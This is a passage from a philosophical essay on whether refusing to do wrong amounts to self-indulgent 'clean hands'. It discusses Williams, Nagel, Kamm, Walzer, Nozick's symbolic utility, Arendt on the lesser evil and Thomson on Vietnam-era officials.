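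His reason is that integrity doesn't relate to motives as virtues do. Generosity gives people a motive of its own, while courage only helps them act on motives they already have. Integrity does neither. A person who shows it acts on what he cares about most deeply, so George will be thinking about chemical weapons. If integrity came with a thought of its own, the thought could only be about oneself. Williams adds that nobody can teach a child integrity directly. One can only get the child to care genuinely about something and to have the qualities he needs to live by it.

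Williams makes a similar point about generosity. A generous man doesn't reason from the premise that he is generous. The thought "he needs help" doesn't set him apart either, because mean people have it too. Williams suggests that the generous man thinks something like "I want to help". Queloz describes this as the difference between expressing a motive in one's deliberation and deliberating about the motive. He compares it to seeing, since we need eyes to see but they don't appear in what we see. George's biographer could explain the refusal by describing George's commitments, although George thought only about the gas.

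Some philosophers do consider integrity a virtue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on integrity lists this view among the most important accounts. Webber (2023) considers the idea that integrity consists partly in having motives that fit together, and points out that a person of integrity can then *want* his motives to fit together, which Williams's account does not allow.

Webber's point seems right. Suppose a politician notices that she keeps voting for things she condemns at home, and decides to stop because she can't bear the inconsistency. She is thinking about herself but not admiring herself, so by Williams's test she is no more self-indulgent than the man who asks what a generous person would do. Williams probably went too far when he treated a concern for one's integrity as suspect in itself. He could have defended George with the weaker claim that a man can show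 integrity by refusing without refusing for the sake of his integrity.

### What "not through me" expresses

A refuser who says "not through me", as in Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle, is certainly talking about himself. Williams grants that the thought is reflexive, but he denies that the words express any motive. If Jim says them, he must have some other motive for not shooting, and there are several possibilities:

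- He may be afraid that killing the man would pollute him. Williams says that a critic might then accuse him of cowardice. People usually wish they could do the thing they are afraid of, as someone who fears water may wish he could swim, but Williams thinks that the fear of pollution may be an exception.
- He may be proud. He could shoot, but he doesn't want it done, and he won't have another man make him do it by supplying him with reasons. Williams thinks that pride alone would be too arbitrary when the lives of innocent people are at stake.
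- He may be refusing to let anyone coerce him, while also having a separate reason not to shoot. Williams includes pressure from inducements and from other people's example, so George could say "not through me" to the older chemist, who offers him a salary and tells him what his rival would do.
- He may simply care about the man he would have to kill. In that case the words show only that he is conscious of refusing.

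Jim could also say "not through me" because he likes the sound of himself saying it. The words are the same whatever his motive, so a critic who has heard nothing else from Jim doesn't yet know why he is refusing. Williams approved of Glover's name for the thought but said that the thought should not be regarded as a principle, presumably because it gives nobody a reason to refuse.

### Why good dispositions cannot always give way

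A utilitarian could accept all of this, agree that Jim's motive is an honest horror of killing, say he is very glad people have it, and still tell Jim to set it aside this once. Williams closes by considering whether someone can consistently want people to have such dispositions and also to set them aside *whenever* utility requires it.

Williams thinks a person cannot be truly affectionate or generous and also decide everything by utilitarian calculation, because a disposition is a pattern of feeling, thinking and acting. A wholeheartedly affectionate or generous man will sometimes do things that the calculation would rule out. If he always calculated and obeyed the result, he would be a different sort of person. Williams says philosophers miss this when they treat practical thinking as if it took up no psychological room. Some utilitarians have imagined an elite who calculate while everyone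 else follows their feelings, but Williams objects that they never describe a form of society in which this could work.

He also rejects the suggestion that Jim should treat his horror as a mere feeling, as Glover's atheist treats his guilt about missing church. Williams points out that someone who has lost his faith wants to be rid of such guilt altogether. But the utilitarian wants Jim to remain horrified by killing for the rest of his life, and to treat the horror as insignificant only when the calculation of consequences favors killing.

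Williams accepts that people learn to make exceptions to keeping promises and telling the truth, and that their feelings adjust up to a point. But he sees no reason to think that most of the dispositions we value could stay as strong if they systematically gave way to utilitarian conclusions.

Some utilitarians say that people should rely on good dispositions in daily life, and that utilitarian reasoning explains why those dispositions are good. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, quotes Williams's later reply to this two-level view, which is that the dispositions will serve their purpose in the theory "only if the agent does not see his character purely instrumentally". If George saw his hatred of chemical weapons only as a means to good results, he would drop it as soon as someone showed him that it was producing bad ones. An attitude he could drop so easily would hardly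 be hatred, and it might not produce the good results either.

### Good motives and wrong acts

Williams answers the accusation of self-indulgence well, but someone with entirely decent motives can still be wrong to refuse. Suppose Jim refuses because he can't bear to kill the man in front of him. He isn't thinking about himself, but nineteen people die who would otherwise have lived.

A utilitarian will say that an admirable disposition led Jim to the wrong choice. Williams would answer that someone who is glad of the disposition can't say that Jim deliberated badly. He would say the same about George's revulsion at poison gas.

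This works only if Jim's disposition means he must refuse. Williams claims only that good dispositions must *sometimes* have this effect. Many people with a proper horror of killing would probably shoot, hating it, if they let themselves think about the other nineteen. If Jim is like them and refuses, the utilitarian can still say that he deliberated badly, without wishing him any less horrified. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, so he can't have believed that a good disposition never gives way. His argument counts against asking people to set their dispositions aside whenever doing so would produce a slightly better outcome, but saving nineteen lives is more than a slight improvement.

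Recent writers mostly agree that Williams's earlier argument about integrity was never meant to justify particular refusals. Venkatesh reads it as the psychological claim that a person can't be committed to something while regarding it as dispensable, which is how a utilitarian has to regard everything except utility. Regarding a commitment as indispensable doesn't mean keeping it whatever happens. Venkatesh observes that you would be dangerously fanatical if you wouldn't give up a project even if Satan promised untold suffering unless you did. Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, argues that Williams was objecting to the demand that an agent deliberate as though his own ethical judgements had no authority. On either reading, Jim can shoot, provided he doesn't find it easy.

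Andreazza (2025) goes further in defence of morality. He argues that an agent can recognise what morality demands, and what he will lose by complying, without compromising his integrity. That seems believable of Jim, who could shoot, loathe what he had done, and remain as opposed to killing as before. It is harder to believe of George, who would have to go to the laboratory every morning. Venkatesh notes that George would probably hear more arguments for the weapons there, would be unable to campaign against them, and would acquire a stake in the work continuing.

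Venkatesh, who is sympathetic to utilitarianism, thinks a utilitarian can use facts like these to let George refuse in more cases than Williams expected. If George's commitment does some good each time he votes, marches or argues with someone, it may do a great deal over several decades, and taking the job would have to do more good than that. Williams's answer to such attempts, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that once a man is prepared to regard his commitment as one more source of utility, "the argument in any serious case is over anyway". That is true of Jim, whose commitment could hardly be worth nineteen lives, but less clearly true of George, since nobody knows how much harm he would prevent by working more slowly than his rival.

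A utilitarian could also want other people to have good dispositions while doing without them himself. Venkatesh borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which a child falls through thin ice while several adults stand around the pond. If two of them went out, everyone would drown, but if you know that nobody else will move, you should go. Similarly, it could be terrible if everyone gave up their commitments but best if you alone did. Williams's complaint about the imaginary elite doesn't apply here, because one person can do this without any special form of society. But that person would have no commitments in Williams's sense. Venkatesh accepts this and suggests that commitment is less attractive than Williams thought.

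Williams's closing argument also can't help Jim decide. It may be good that the world contains people who can't bring themselves to kill, and a spectator can consider that when judging what Jim did. But if Jim refuses *because* it is good that the world contains people like him, he is thinking about the value of his own character, which is what Glover and Williams both objected to. He has to decide by thinking about the man he would shoot and the nineteen others.

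## Reasons to refuse that concern other people

Someone who won't kill an innocent person can say that he owes it to that person not to kill him, a reason that has nothing to do with his own virtue. Nagel (1972) defended a view of this kind in *War and Massacre*, while the United States was bombing villages in Vietnam. He called it absolutism, the view that no good result can justify certain acts, such as murder and torture.

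Nagel says that absolutists must avoid murder at all costs, which is different from preventing it at all costs. If an absolutist only ranked murder as the worst thing that can happen, he could commit one murder to prevent two. He still tries to prevent as much harm as he can without committing one of the forbidden acts.

### Nagel on moral purity

A critic may say that absolutists put their own moral purity first. Nagel imagines someone saying this on behalf of Harry Truman, the president who ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. The critic argues that a public servant has no right to put his own clean hands above the lives of large numbers of people. A public servant who believes that the alternatives are worse must give the order and carry the burden of the deaths. Nagel concedes that absolutism might be self-indulgent if it rested on a duty to keep oneself pure, but he thinks the critic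 is confused in two ways.

First, a concern for purity can't be what makes murder wrong, because murder would stain Truman only if it were already wrong. The basic reason not to murder must therefore be something else. Similarly, a man who won't steal because it would make him a thief hasn't explained what is wrong with theft.

Nagel also argues that nobody can be justified in sacrificing his moral integrity. If Truman was right to give the order, he kept his integrity by giving it. Any theory that distinguishes right from wrong requires people to do what keeps them morally pure, simply because it requires them to do what is right. A utilitarian in Jim's position who shoots the captive therefore has hands as clean, by his own standards, as an absolutist who refuses.

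The first argument is convincing, but it is about absolutism, not particular absolutists. A man can believe that murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and still refuse to kill on some occasion mainly because he likes to think of himself as incorruptible. Williams calls this reflexive concern, and no argument about the basis of the prohibition can rule it out.

The second argument is weaker because it assumes that doing the right thing never leaves a person morally tainted. Walzer and Bonhoeffer both deny this, and by the end of the paper Nagel seems to doubt it too. He describes what he calls a moral blind alley, where every course is wrong. Someone who has got engaged to two people is in one through his own fault. Nagel thinks that the world, or other people's actions, might put an innocent person in the same position. If so, that person can't stay pure by choosing well,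 and a critic could sensibly ask him to stop trying to.

### Justifying an act to its victim

Nagel's own explanation of absolutism starts from the relation between an attacker and the person he attacks. He thinks hostility has to respond to something about its target. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you can argue about the fare, but you shouldn't mock his accent or flatten his tyre. If a soldier is throwing grenades at you, you may fire at him, but not machine-gun his wife and children nearby to distract him.

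Nagel tentatively connects this with whether you could justify what you are doing to the person you are doing it to. You can tell someone you leave behind on a sinking ship that you have to save the others. You can tell a child who is having painful surgery that he would want it if he understood. Even a soldier with a bayonet can say, "It's either you or me." But Nagel thinks you can't really tell a prisoner that you have to pull out his fingernails because you need the names of his confederates, or tell the people of Hiroshima that you have to burn them to give their government a reason to surrender.

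A utilitarian would be willing to justify his actions to his victims if he thought the reasons were good enough. Nagel answers that the utilitarian would really be justifying himself to the world at large, and expecting the victim to agree as a reasonable member of it. But treating someone horribly puts you in a special relation to him, and you may have to defend what you do in terms of that relation.

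Nagel admits that this idea needs much more work. The man on the ship dies so that others can live, and he may find that no more acceptable than the prisoner finds the torture. The obvious difference is that the rescuer leaves the man to drown, while the torturer does something to the prisoner. But Nagel was hoping to explain why that difference matters, so he can't rely on it here.

The test also, surprisingly, supports accepting in Jim's case. Before Jim picks anyone, each captive is certain to die if he refuses, but has a 19 in 20 chance of living if he accepts and chooses at random. Jim can explain this to each of them, including the man he ends up shooting, and they are already begging him to accept. The man he picks may change his mind, but Jim can still truthfully tell him that Pedro would otherwise have killed him within minutes. Nobody can say anything comparable to the prisoner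 under torture. So if Jim refuses out of respect for the captives, he has to explain why he is ignoring their pleas.

### One killing that prevents five

The man Jim would shoot is about to die anyway, so the case doesn't tell us much about killing someone who is otherwise safe. *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* (Burri, 2014) adapts a case from the American philosopher Frances Kamm that tells us more. A murderer has tied five people to a track and sent a runaway trolley towards them. You are on a bridge over the track, next to a very large stranger. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley, and he will die. If you don't, the murderer will have killed five people.

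Most people think you may not push him. That is puzzling if our objection is to killing, because pushing him would result in one killing instead of five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results. A rule against such an act is called a constraint.

Some deontologists base constraints on the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes their idea as each person's duty to keep his own agency free of moral taint. According to Burri, Nagel later defended a version of this idea, arguing that when you intend to harm someone, the evil becomes your own creation and is magnified from your point of view, so that it can outweigh greater evils that other people cause.

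The encyclopedia reports that many people find a "narcissistic flavor" in this approach, because it seems to let each of us avoid doing wrong while the world gets much worse. Critics dislike how much depends on whether the killing is *mine*. They are not accusing such deontologists of egoism, since the duties can be duties to other people. This is probably the theory behind Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle, if it has one, and critics who accuse refusers of keeping their hands clean have a point against this theory.

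Burri also objects that your own point of view may excuse you from pushing the stranger without forbidding you to. Pushing him may be so great an evil from that point of view that nobody can demand it of you. But if you admit that one death is better than five from an impartial point of view, it is hard to see why you may not adopt the impartial one and push.

In Kamm's variation on the case, you tied the five people to the track and started the trolley yourself. You now regret it, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push the stranger. Kamm thinks you still may not push him, and Burri agrees. This is another difficulty for the view that what matters is how much killing you do yourself. That view implies you should push, because you will then have killed one person instead of five.

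Kamm's version helps us judge the charge of clean hands. In the original case, someone who wants a clean record and someone who respects the stranger will both leave him alone, so we can't tell them apart by what they do. In her version, only the person who wants a clean record would push the stranger, because doing so would improve that record. If you share Kamm's judgement, your objection to pushing can't be only a concern for your own record. A defender of the agent-based view could reply that you should attend to what you are doing *now*, not to your lifetime total. That gives the right answer, but the defender would have to explain why the present act is so special, and the most natural explanation is that the stranger is alive and you would be killing him.

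Kamm bases the constraint on the victim instead. In her view, people's rights express their inviolability, which depends on what others are permitted to do to them. If you may not push the stranger even to save five people, he is highly inviolable, and so are you and the five on the track. When the murderer kills his victims, he treats them in a way that their status forbids, but he doesn't reduce their inviolability. Likewise, leaving the stranger alone doesn't imply that it was all right to kill the five. Burri compares this to the case of a student who didn't study for a test. He may not cheat, but that doesn't mean it was fine for him not to study.

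Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, objected that if you were allowed to push the stranger, each of us would be less inviolable but more *saveable*, since other people could do more to rescue us. It isn't clear why inviolability should make us more important than saveability would. Burri accepts this objection to Kamm's argument from importance. She proposes instead that strong rights suit creatures like us, because people who plan their lives rationally have good reason to value having the final say over their own bodies and minds.

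The stranger can therefore say that his body is his own, and that the five people's danger doesn't make it available to you. That reason concerns him, but it doesn't settle how many lives would be enough to override it. Nagel thought it right to keep to absolutist restrictions unless the case for violating them was overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain. Even then, he wrote, violating them "does not become all right".

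Victim-based constraints still restrict each person's own actions, and the encyclopedia suggests that they work best that way. If the stranger's right only gave everyone a reason to reduce the number of violations, that right would count in favour of pushing him. So someone who refuses will naturally say "I can't do this to him". As with "not through me", the "I" doesn't show that the speaker is refusing for his own sake.

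It is harder for George to find a victim to whom he owes a refusal. Nobody in particular will die because he takes the job, and if he works more slowly than his rival, the people whom the weapons might kill would presumably want him to take it. He could tell them so, but the torturer could not say the same to his prisoner. The case would be different if George invented a gas that his rival would never have thought of.

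### Whether a refuser's hands stay clean

The charge of keeping one's hands clean assumes that refusing does keep them clean. Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, observes that philosophers have mostly taken a position on this without arguing for it, and sometimes take both positions in the same paper. She discusses a politician who must decide whether to order the torture of a prisoner who may know where bombs are hidden. Walzer says that the politician remains innocent if he refuses. Nick calls this view asymmetrical, because only ordering the torture would dirty his hands. She defends the symmetrical view, that either choice would, both here and in *Can our Hands Stay Clean?* (2019).

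Her main argument is that a value keeps its importance even when a person doesn't act on it. The politician is committed both to not torturing and to protecting the people she represents. If she refuses to torture, she acts on the first commitment but fails to honour the second, which she still has. To think of her hands as clean, she would have to separate her decision from the deaths that followed it.

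Nick also considers the defence that refusing violates nobody's rights. Five patients who need organs have no right to be saved by a surgeon killing a sixth person, so perhaps the citizens have no right to a rescue that requires torture. She replies that rights against interference don't always override rights to assistance. For example, a walker who finds an injured man may break into a cabin to get him food and water.

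But the cabin owner loses only a window and some tins. The example shows that a right to help can defeat a right to property, but leaves open whether it can defeat a right not to be tortured or killed. It also matters that Nick's politician took a job that includes protecting citizens, because you made no such promise to the five people on the track. If you leave the stranger alone, you have good reason to grieve for the five, but it doesn't follow that you have wronged them.

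A symmetrical view is therefore more plausible for people with special duties on both sides, such as George, who has children to support. Even if he is right to refuse, his children will have less, and he owes them some explanation. Jim's position is closer to yours on the bridge, though he has less excuse for refusing, since he could save nineteen people by an act that leaves the twentieth no worse off.

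Eggert (2023), in *Dirty hands defended*, argues that an act can be permissible all things considered and still wrong someone. If she is right, a permissible act of torture still wrongs the prisoner. Her argument leaves open whether a permissible refusal also wrongs the people it fails to save. To establish that it does, Nick has to show that those people have a claim on the politician, not only an interest in her decision.

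Nick thinks an asymmetrical view encourages self-centredness, because a politician who refused might feel proud of having stuck to her principles while hundreds of people died. Such pride would be grotesque, but someone can believe that refusing leaves her hands clean without feeling proud or refusing *in order to* keep them clean. Nick says her arguments are not decisive, but if she is right to reject the asymmetrical view, the critic has to give up the phrase "clean hands" for every refusal of this kind. He can still say that the refuser chose the dirtier option and that she wrongly believes she is clean, which is a different fault from caring too much about being clean.

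### Protest that changes nothing

Sometimes everybody knows that a refusal doesn't protect anyone. The American philosopher Thomas Hill discusses such acts in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill 1991, first published in 1979). He says that people usually protest against an injustice to stop it, prevent another, or at least touch some consciences. But the wrongdoers may be unwilling to change and the protest risky, with long-range effects that are tiny or as harmful as they are helpful. Even then, some people think that one can't stand silently by, while others think the protest is foolish and suspect the protester of a self-righteous wish to be or look pure.

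Hill finds the sceptics' position easy to understand, because they judge protests by their probable results. It is harder to say what the protester gets right. Hill suggests that a person may have good reason to dissociate himself from an evil even when he can't reduce it.

Nagel's paper contains an example. When Oxford University decided to give Truman an honorary degree, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught there, opposed it. She lost, and published a pamphlet explaining why she thought his decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki was murder. Her protest could not help the dead. But the university was honouring Truman in the name of its members, including her, and her protest kept it from doing so in her name unchallenged.

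A person's reason for dissociating herself from something can concern other people, even though the act is in a sense about herself and a critic may therefore think it self-indulgent. Anscombe had a reason to dissociate herself from Truman's honorary degree only because of what had happened to the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Similarly, a man who insists on going to a friend's funeral is talking about where he himself will be, but nobody thinks he is going for his own sake.

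On this account, a person can dissociate himself from a wrong only if he has some connection with it. A farmer in Peru who had never heard of Oxford, for example, had no connection to withdraw from. People who work for an organisation do have such a connection, because others may reasonably take their silence for agreement. According to *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024), we sometimes hold people complicit just because they knew about wrongdoing in their company and said nothing.

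That can't be true of every silence. Bonhoeffer could hardly have helped fourteen Jews reach Switzerland through military intelligence while publicly denouncing the regime. He judged that keeping quiet would do more good, and it would be perverse to call him complicit. Hill's argument is strongest when silence would achieve no more than protest, because protesting then deprives the victims of nothing, and the protester usually takes the risk himself.

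### Nozick's formula

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher best known for his political theory, tried to say how much a symbolic reason should count. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he proposed that the value of an act is a weighted sum of three kinds of utility:

DV(A) = w_c × CU(A) + w_e × EU(A) + w_s × SU(A)

DV(A) is the decision value of act A, and a rational person chooses the act with the highest decision value. CU is causal utility, the value of the results the act is likely to cause. EU is evidential utility, the value of what the act makes it reasonable to expect, whether or not the act causes it. SU is symbolic utility, the value the act has because of what it stands for. The weights set how much each kind of utility counts.

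Symbolic utility doesn't depend on the chance of success. A protest against a war can stand for peace just as fully when peace is unlikely.

Suppose George's rival is exactly as zealous as George would be, so refusing has no effect on the weapons. Using invented numbers, let the salary be worth 10 to George's family. There is a 2 per cent chance that the laboratory will close because too few chemists will work there, and closing would be worth 200. George can't change that chance, so it adds 0.02 × 200 = 4 to the causal utility of both choices.

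His choice may still be evidence about other chemists, if people with his training tend to think alike. Suppose the chance of closure is 3 per cent given that he refuses and 1 per cent given that he accepts. This adds 6 to the evidential utility of refusing and 2 to that of accepting. Finally, suppose refusing stands for opposition to chemical warfare, worth 15, and accepting stands for going along with it, worth −5.

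| | Accept | Refuse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal utility | 10 + 4 = 14 | 4 | 10 for accepting |
| Evidential utility | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 | 6 for accepting |
| Symbolic utility | −5 | 15 | 20 for refusing |

Suppose the weights add up to 1 and the causal and evidential weights are equal. If the symbolic weight is *s*, each of the others is (1 − *s*)/2. Accepting is then ahead by 16 × (1 − *s*)/2 = 8(1 − *s*) on the first two rows combined, and refusing is ahead by 20*s* on the third. The two are equal when 8(1 − *s*) = 20*s*, which gives *s* = 8/28, or about 0.29, so George should refuse if he gives symbolic utility more than about 29 per cent of the total weight. If he ignores the evidential row and divides the weight between the other two, he should refuse if he gives symbolic utility more than a third.

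The same calculation gives Jim very little support for refusing. Suppose each life is worth 100, so that shooting is ahead by 1,900 both causally and evidentially, and refusing has the same symbolic advantage of 20. Refusing then wins only if the symbolic weight is above 1,900/1,920, or about 99 per cent. Jim could claim that refusing to kill has far more symbolic value than refusing a job, but that value would have to equal the value of nineteen lives to bring the threshold down even to a half.

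The formula is more useful for showing what someone must believe than for deciding what he should do. Nozick leaves the weights open, and George can get the answer he wants by changing either the symbolic weight or the symbolic utility. If he raises his symbolic advantage from 20 to 40, the threshold falls from 29 per cent to about 17 per cent. Someone who already wants to refuse can easily choose numbers that support refusing.

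### Waste, secrecy and display

One objection is that symbolic value can excuse almost any waste. Nozick observed that people may keep supporting minimum wage laws or drug laws because these stand for helping the poor or opposing drugs, even when they have evidence that the laws don't work. Someone could likewise value a refusal for what it stands for, and feel that he had opposed the weapons while his family went short of money.

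The formula includes the family's loss but leaves out who bears it. Anscombe risked her own standing at Oxford, but George's gesture would also cost his children money, and they might reasonably want him to give the gesture less weight than he would if he lived alone. If two gestures stand for the same thing, he should choose the one that costs his family less. He might write to a newspaper about the laboratory, but as Glover saw, he would look like a hypocrite if he worked there.

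Secrecy raises a different problem. Suppose George tells the older chemist that he is declining because the commute is too long, and never tells anyone the real reason. Hill's kind of reason then seems to lose much of its force, since no one will take George for a supporter or an opponent of the research. Nozick could still say that the refusal stands for something to George himself. But then George is the only audience for his refusal, which is uncomfortably close to admiring himself in private.

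Even a secret refusal can concern other people, however. A widow may tend her husband's grave for years with nobody watching. The grave stands for him, and she is thinking about him, not about how faithful she is. George's secret refusal can be similar if he is thinking about people who have died from gas. This is still a weaker reason than a public protest would give him, and he might do better to tell the older chemist the truth.

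Once other people are watching, someone who meant to express a view may start trying to show what he is like. A chemist who resigns from the laboratory to show what he thinks of the weapons might hold a press conference when he could have done more by quietly taking what he knew to an arms inspector. We would need experiments, rather than Nozick's formula, to find out whether people who make such gestures then do less for the cause.

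Publicity alone doesn't prove that this has happened, because a protest usually has to be public to express anything. A better test is what the protester does when the gesture would hurt the people it is meant to honour. Suppose a government beats its political prisoners whenever someone abroad denounces it, and the prisoners' families ask for silence. A protester who cares about the prisoners has a strong reason to stop. If he carries on because he couldn't live with himself otherwise, the critic's accusation is probably fair.

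## The charge turned on the compromised insider

A person who does terrible things so that others don't have to can be as self-absorbed as someone who refuses to do them. He sees himself as strong enough to give up his innocence for everybody's sake, and he may become prouder of that than a refuser is of keeping his hands clean. If George takes the laboratory job, he may tell his friends what a sacrifice he made and never check whether he has slowed the research.

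The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands quotes a line from W. H. Auden's poem "Spain" about "the conscious acceptance of guilt in the necessary murder". The line describes the killer's feelings but not his victim. Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, finds something similar in philosophical writing about dirty hands, which presents politicians as brave servants of the public who "choose to ruin themselves for the rest of us". He calls this political martyrdom and thinks it makes the theory seductive.

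### Walzer on Weber's hero and Camus's assassins

Walzer's suffering servant, who lies and kills with a heavy heart, is his version of the politician at the end of Weber's lecture, who uses violence for a good cause and knows that he is endangering his soul. Walzer wants politicians to have an inner life something like this. He observes that Machiavelli never tells us what his prince thinks of himself, and that readers want a record of the man's anguish. A politician who knows that the public wants anguish therefore has a reason to show it.

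Walzer objects that Weber leaves the politician to suffer for his wrongdoing in his own conscience. Walzer thinks this suffering sometimes needs to be public, because, like punishment, it confirms that certain acts are wrong. It also needs a limit, because nobody should want to be ruled by people who think they have lost their souls. On Weber's account, a politician can go on committing crimes for as long as he can bear to, so one minister might authorise fifty tortures where a more sensitive one would stop at two. Walzer argues that the limit ought to depend on what the public can bear.

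Walzer prefers the terrorists in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for their cause in tsarist Russia and are ready to die for having killed. Their execution completes what they set out to do, and they die happy. Walzer finds this extreme but thinks the idea behind it is sensible, and he compares it to civil disobedience. Someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons commits a definite crime and should suffer a definite penalty, after which his hands are about as clean as human hands can be. People have to look closely at the crime to decide on the penalty.

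Walzer admits that politicians with dirty hands are rarely punished for breaking moral rules, because they act in an official capacity. Ideally we would honour such a politician for the good he had done and punish him for the bad, but Walzer can think of no authority, except a priest, to whom we could give that job.

Camus's assassins are also an odd cure for self-absorption. A man who dies happy on the scaffold, sure that his hands are clean again, may still be thinking about himself, and his death does nothing for the family of the person he killed. In a footnote, Walzer mentions Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. That seems better, because the victim benefits from the penalty. A minister who had authorised torture could give the prisoner's lawyers the file, plead guilty and pay whatever a court awarded. He would find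 this much less glorious than the scaffold, and other people would decide what he owed.

### Arendt on the lesser evil

After the war, people who had served Hitler's government accused those who had refused to serve it of keeping their hands clean. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, describes their argument in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, reprinted in The Montreal Review. In endless variations, they said that they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things and had helped at least some people, while those who withdrew had shirked all responsibility and thought only of saving their precious souls.

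Arendt concedes that the argument might have made political sense if someone had overthrown the regime, or even tried to, in its very early stages. She thinks that only insiders can overthrow a totalitarian government, unless it loses a war. But the people who made this argument were usually civil servants, not the conspirators. Hitler had inherited these civil servants from the previous republic, and Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, inherited them in turn. She says that neither government could have survived without their expert knowledge.

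Some defendants in the postwar trials also said they had been cogs, and that someone else would have done the work if they hadn't. Arendt accepts this as a description of how bureaucracies run. But a court tries a person, and will ask why he became a cog or remained one. The excuse also undermines the first defence, because if anyone in the official's place would have done exactly what he did, he prevented nothing by staying.

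Arendt's political objection to choosing the lesser evil is that people who choose it "forget very quickly that they chose evil". Her example is the measures against the Jews that led up to their extermination, which were introduced very gradually. People accepted each one on the ground that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She believed that the regime deliberately used lesser evils to condition officials and the public to accept evil as such.

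This could happen to an official who reasoned carefully at every stage. Each time, he compares the proposed measure with something worse that might happen if he refuses, rather than with what he would have tolerated when he started. He can therefore find each step defensible and still end up accepting what he would have rejected with horror on his first day.

It doesn't follow that the lesser evil is always the wrong choice. Jim has one decision to make, and nineteen people will live if he shoots. But Arendt's example gives him a reason to wonder what the captain will do next. If the captain learns that visitors will shoot people for him, he may threaten another twenty when the next visitor arrives. Arendt also doesn't show that earlier refusals would have stopped the killing in Germany, and anyone an official did save would have been glad that he had stayed in his post.

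Her account of the people who refused sounds surprisingly self-regarding. In a passage quoted in *Xu Zhangrun vs. Tsinghua University* (Barmé, 2019), she says they asked how far they could still live in peace with themselves after committing certain deeds. They did not think that doing nothing would change the world for the better. Glover might have said that they valued their own peace of mind too highly. But she adds that they chose to die when they were forced to take part. By Williams's test of how much a person gives up, that is good evidence that they were not just flattering themselves.

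Arendt describes much worse self-absorption in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. The killers she describes took no pleasure in killing and felt the pity that normal people feel at the sight of physical suffering. According to a passage reproduced on the quotations site WIST, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, overcame their pity by directing it towards the killers themselves. A murderer who might have said "What horrible things I did to people!" could instead talk about the horrible things he had to watch and how heavily the task weighed on him.

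Walzer suspected suffering servants of hypocrisy or masochism, but such a man need not be guilty of either. His distress may be real, and it began as pity for his victims. So even sincere distress doesn't show that someone understands the wrong he is doing. Arendt calls Himmler's trick "probably very effective", which is a believable guess about what these men thought and felt. Jim is nothing like them, but he would make a similar mistake if he came home and told everyone about the awful thing he had had to do without mentioning the man he shot.

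### The effectiveness trap

People can also get into the habit of accepting lesser evils without someone like Himmler teaching them to. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Thomson (1968) asks what became of officials who doubted the Vietnam War. He had been one of them while working as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966.

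He says that the most ominous thing anyone could whisper about an official was that he was beginning to lose his effectiveness, a mysterious mixture of training, style and connections. To keep it, officials who disagreed with the war held their tongues in front of the President and his senior advisers. Some were rich and famous men whose place in history was secure. The same fear kept them from resigning, since an American official who leaves has no seat in parliament from which to go on arguing. Put in order, the process Thomson describes goes roughly like this:

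1. An official who doubts the policy can change it only by persuading the people above him, so he needs them to go on listening.
2. He expects to lose some of their goodwill whenever he objects. He gives way on this issue so that he can be effective on a later one.
3. If he does object, his colleagues make his dissent feel at home. They encouraged George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and from time to time asked him to speak his piece. Thomson assumes that Ball felt good because he had fought for righteousness, and that the others felt good because they had given him a full hearing.
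4. His superiors use him to calm the critics outside. One of Thomson's colleagues, a doubter who had dealt with the region since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to put a question mark after the title, and lost.
5. By now he has helped to carry out the policy. Thomson says that people acquire a stake in decisions they take part in, and that changing their minds later means repudiating a whole chain of them. He is talking about the men in charge, but a doubter who writes their pamphlets probably acquires a stake too.
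6. When the next decision comes, he has the same reason to save his influence as before, and less chance of using it successfully.

Waiting can be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official will face five decisions about the war. If he has kept quiet until then, he has a 10 per cent chance of changing any decision he openly opposes. Once he has opposed one, his chance falls to 2 per cent for each of the rest. The first four decisions each have an importance of 1, and the last has an importance of *V*. If he opposes all five, his expected effect is 0.10 + 3 × 0.02 + 0.02*V*, or 0.16 + 0.02*V*. If he waits for the last, it is 0.10*V*. Waiting is better only if *V* is more than 2. If the government's commitments have halved both of his chances by the last decision, *V* has to be more than 4.

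The insider should save his influence if he has good reason to expect a much more important decision that will still be open when it reaches him. But if he tells himself before every decision that the next one will matter more, he will never use that influence.

In Thomson's view, the most important chance to get out of Vietnam came in 1964. That summer President Johnson asked his advisers for as wide a range of options as possible, to consider after the election. They converged on bombing North Vietnam, and presented it with two phony alternatives that amounted to blowing up the world or running away. Anyone who had been saving his influence should have used it then. Some officials who wanted peace and strongly opposed the bombing did speak up, but they recommended sending ground troops to the South, to have something to bargain with at an early peace conference. Other peace-seekers favoured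 bombing because they hoped it would force the North to negotiate. By late 1965 the United States was bombing the North and had ground troops in the South, but no negotiations were in sight.

Vanity was only part of this. Thomson confesses that he felt considerable dignity and acceptance when his employer called him his "favorite dove", so he enjoyed being the dissenter while the dissent achieved very little. But an entirely modest official could reason through the same six steps. Thomson was recalling events he had taken part in, and nobody can test how the war would have gone with more outspoken doubters. He allows that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or had left sooner than he did, in 1966.

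### Whether the theory of dirty hands encourages bad leaders

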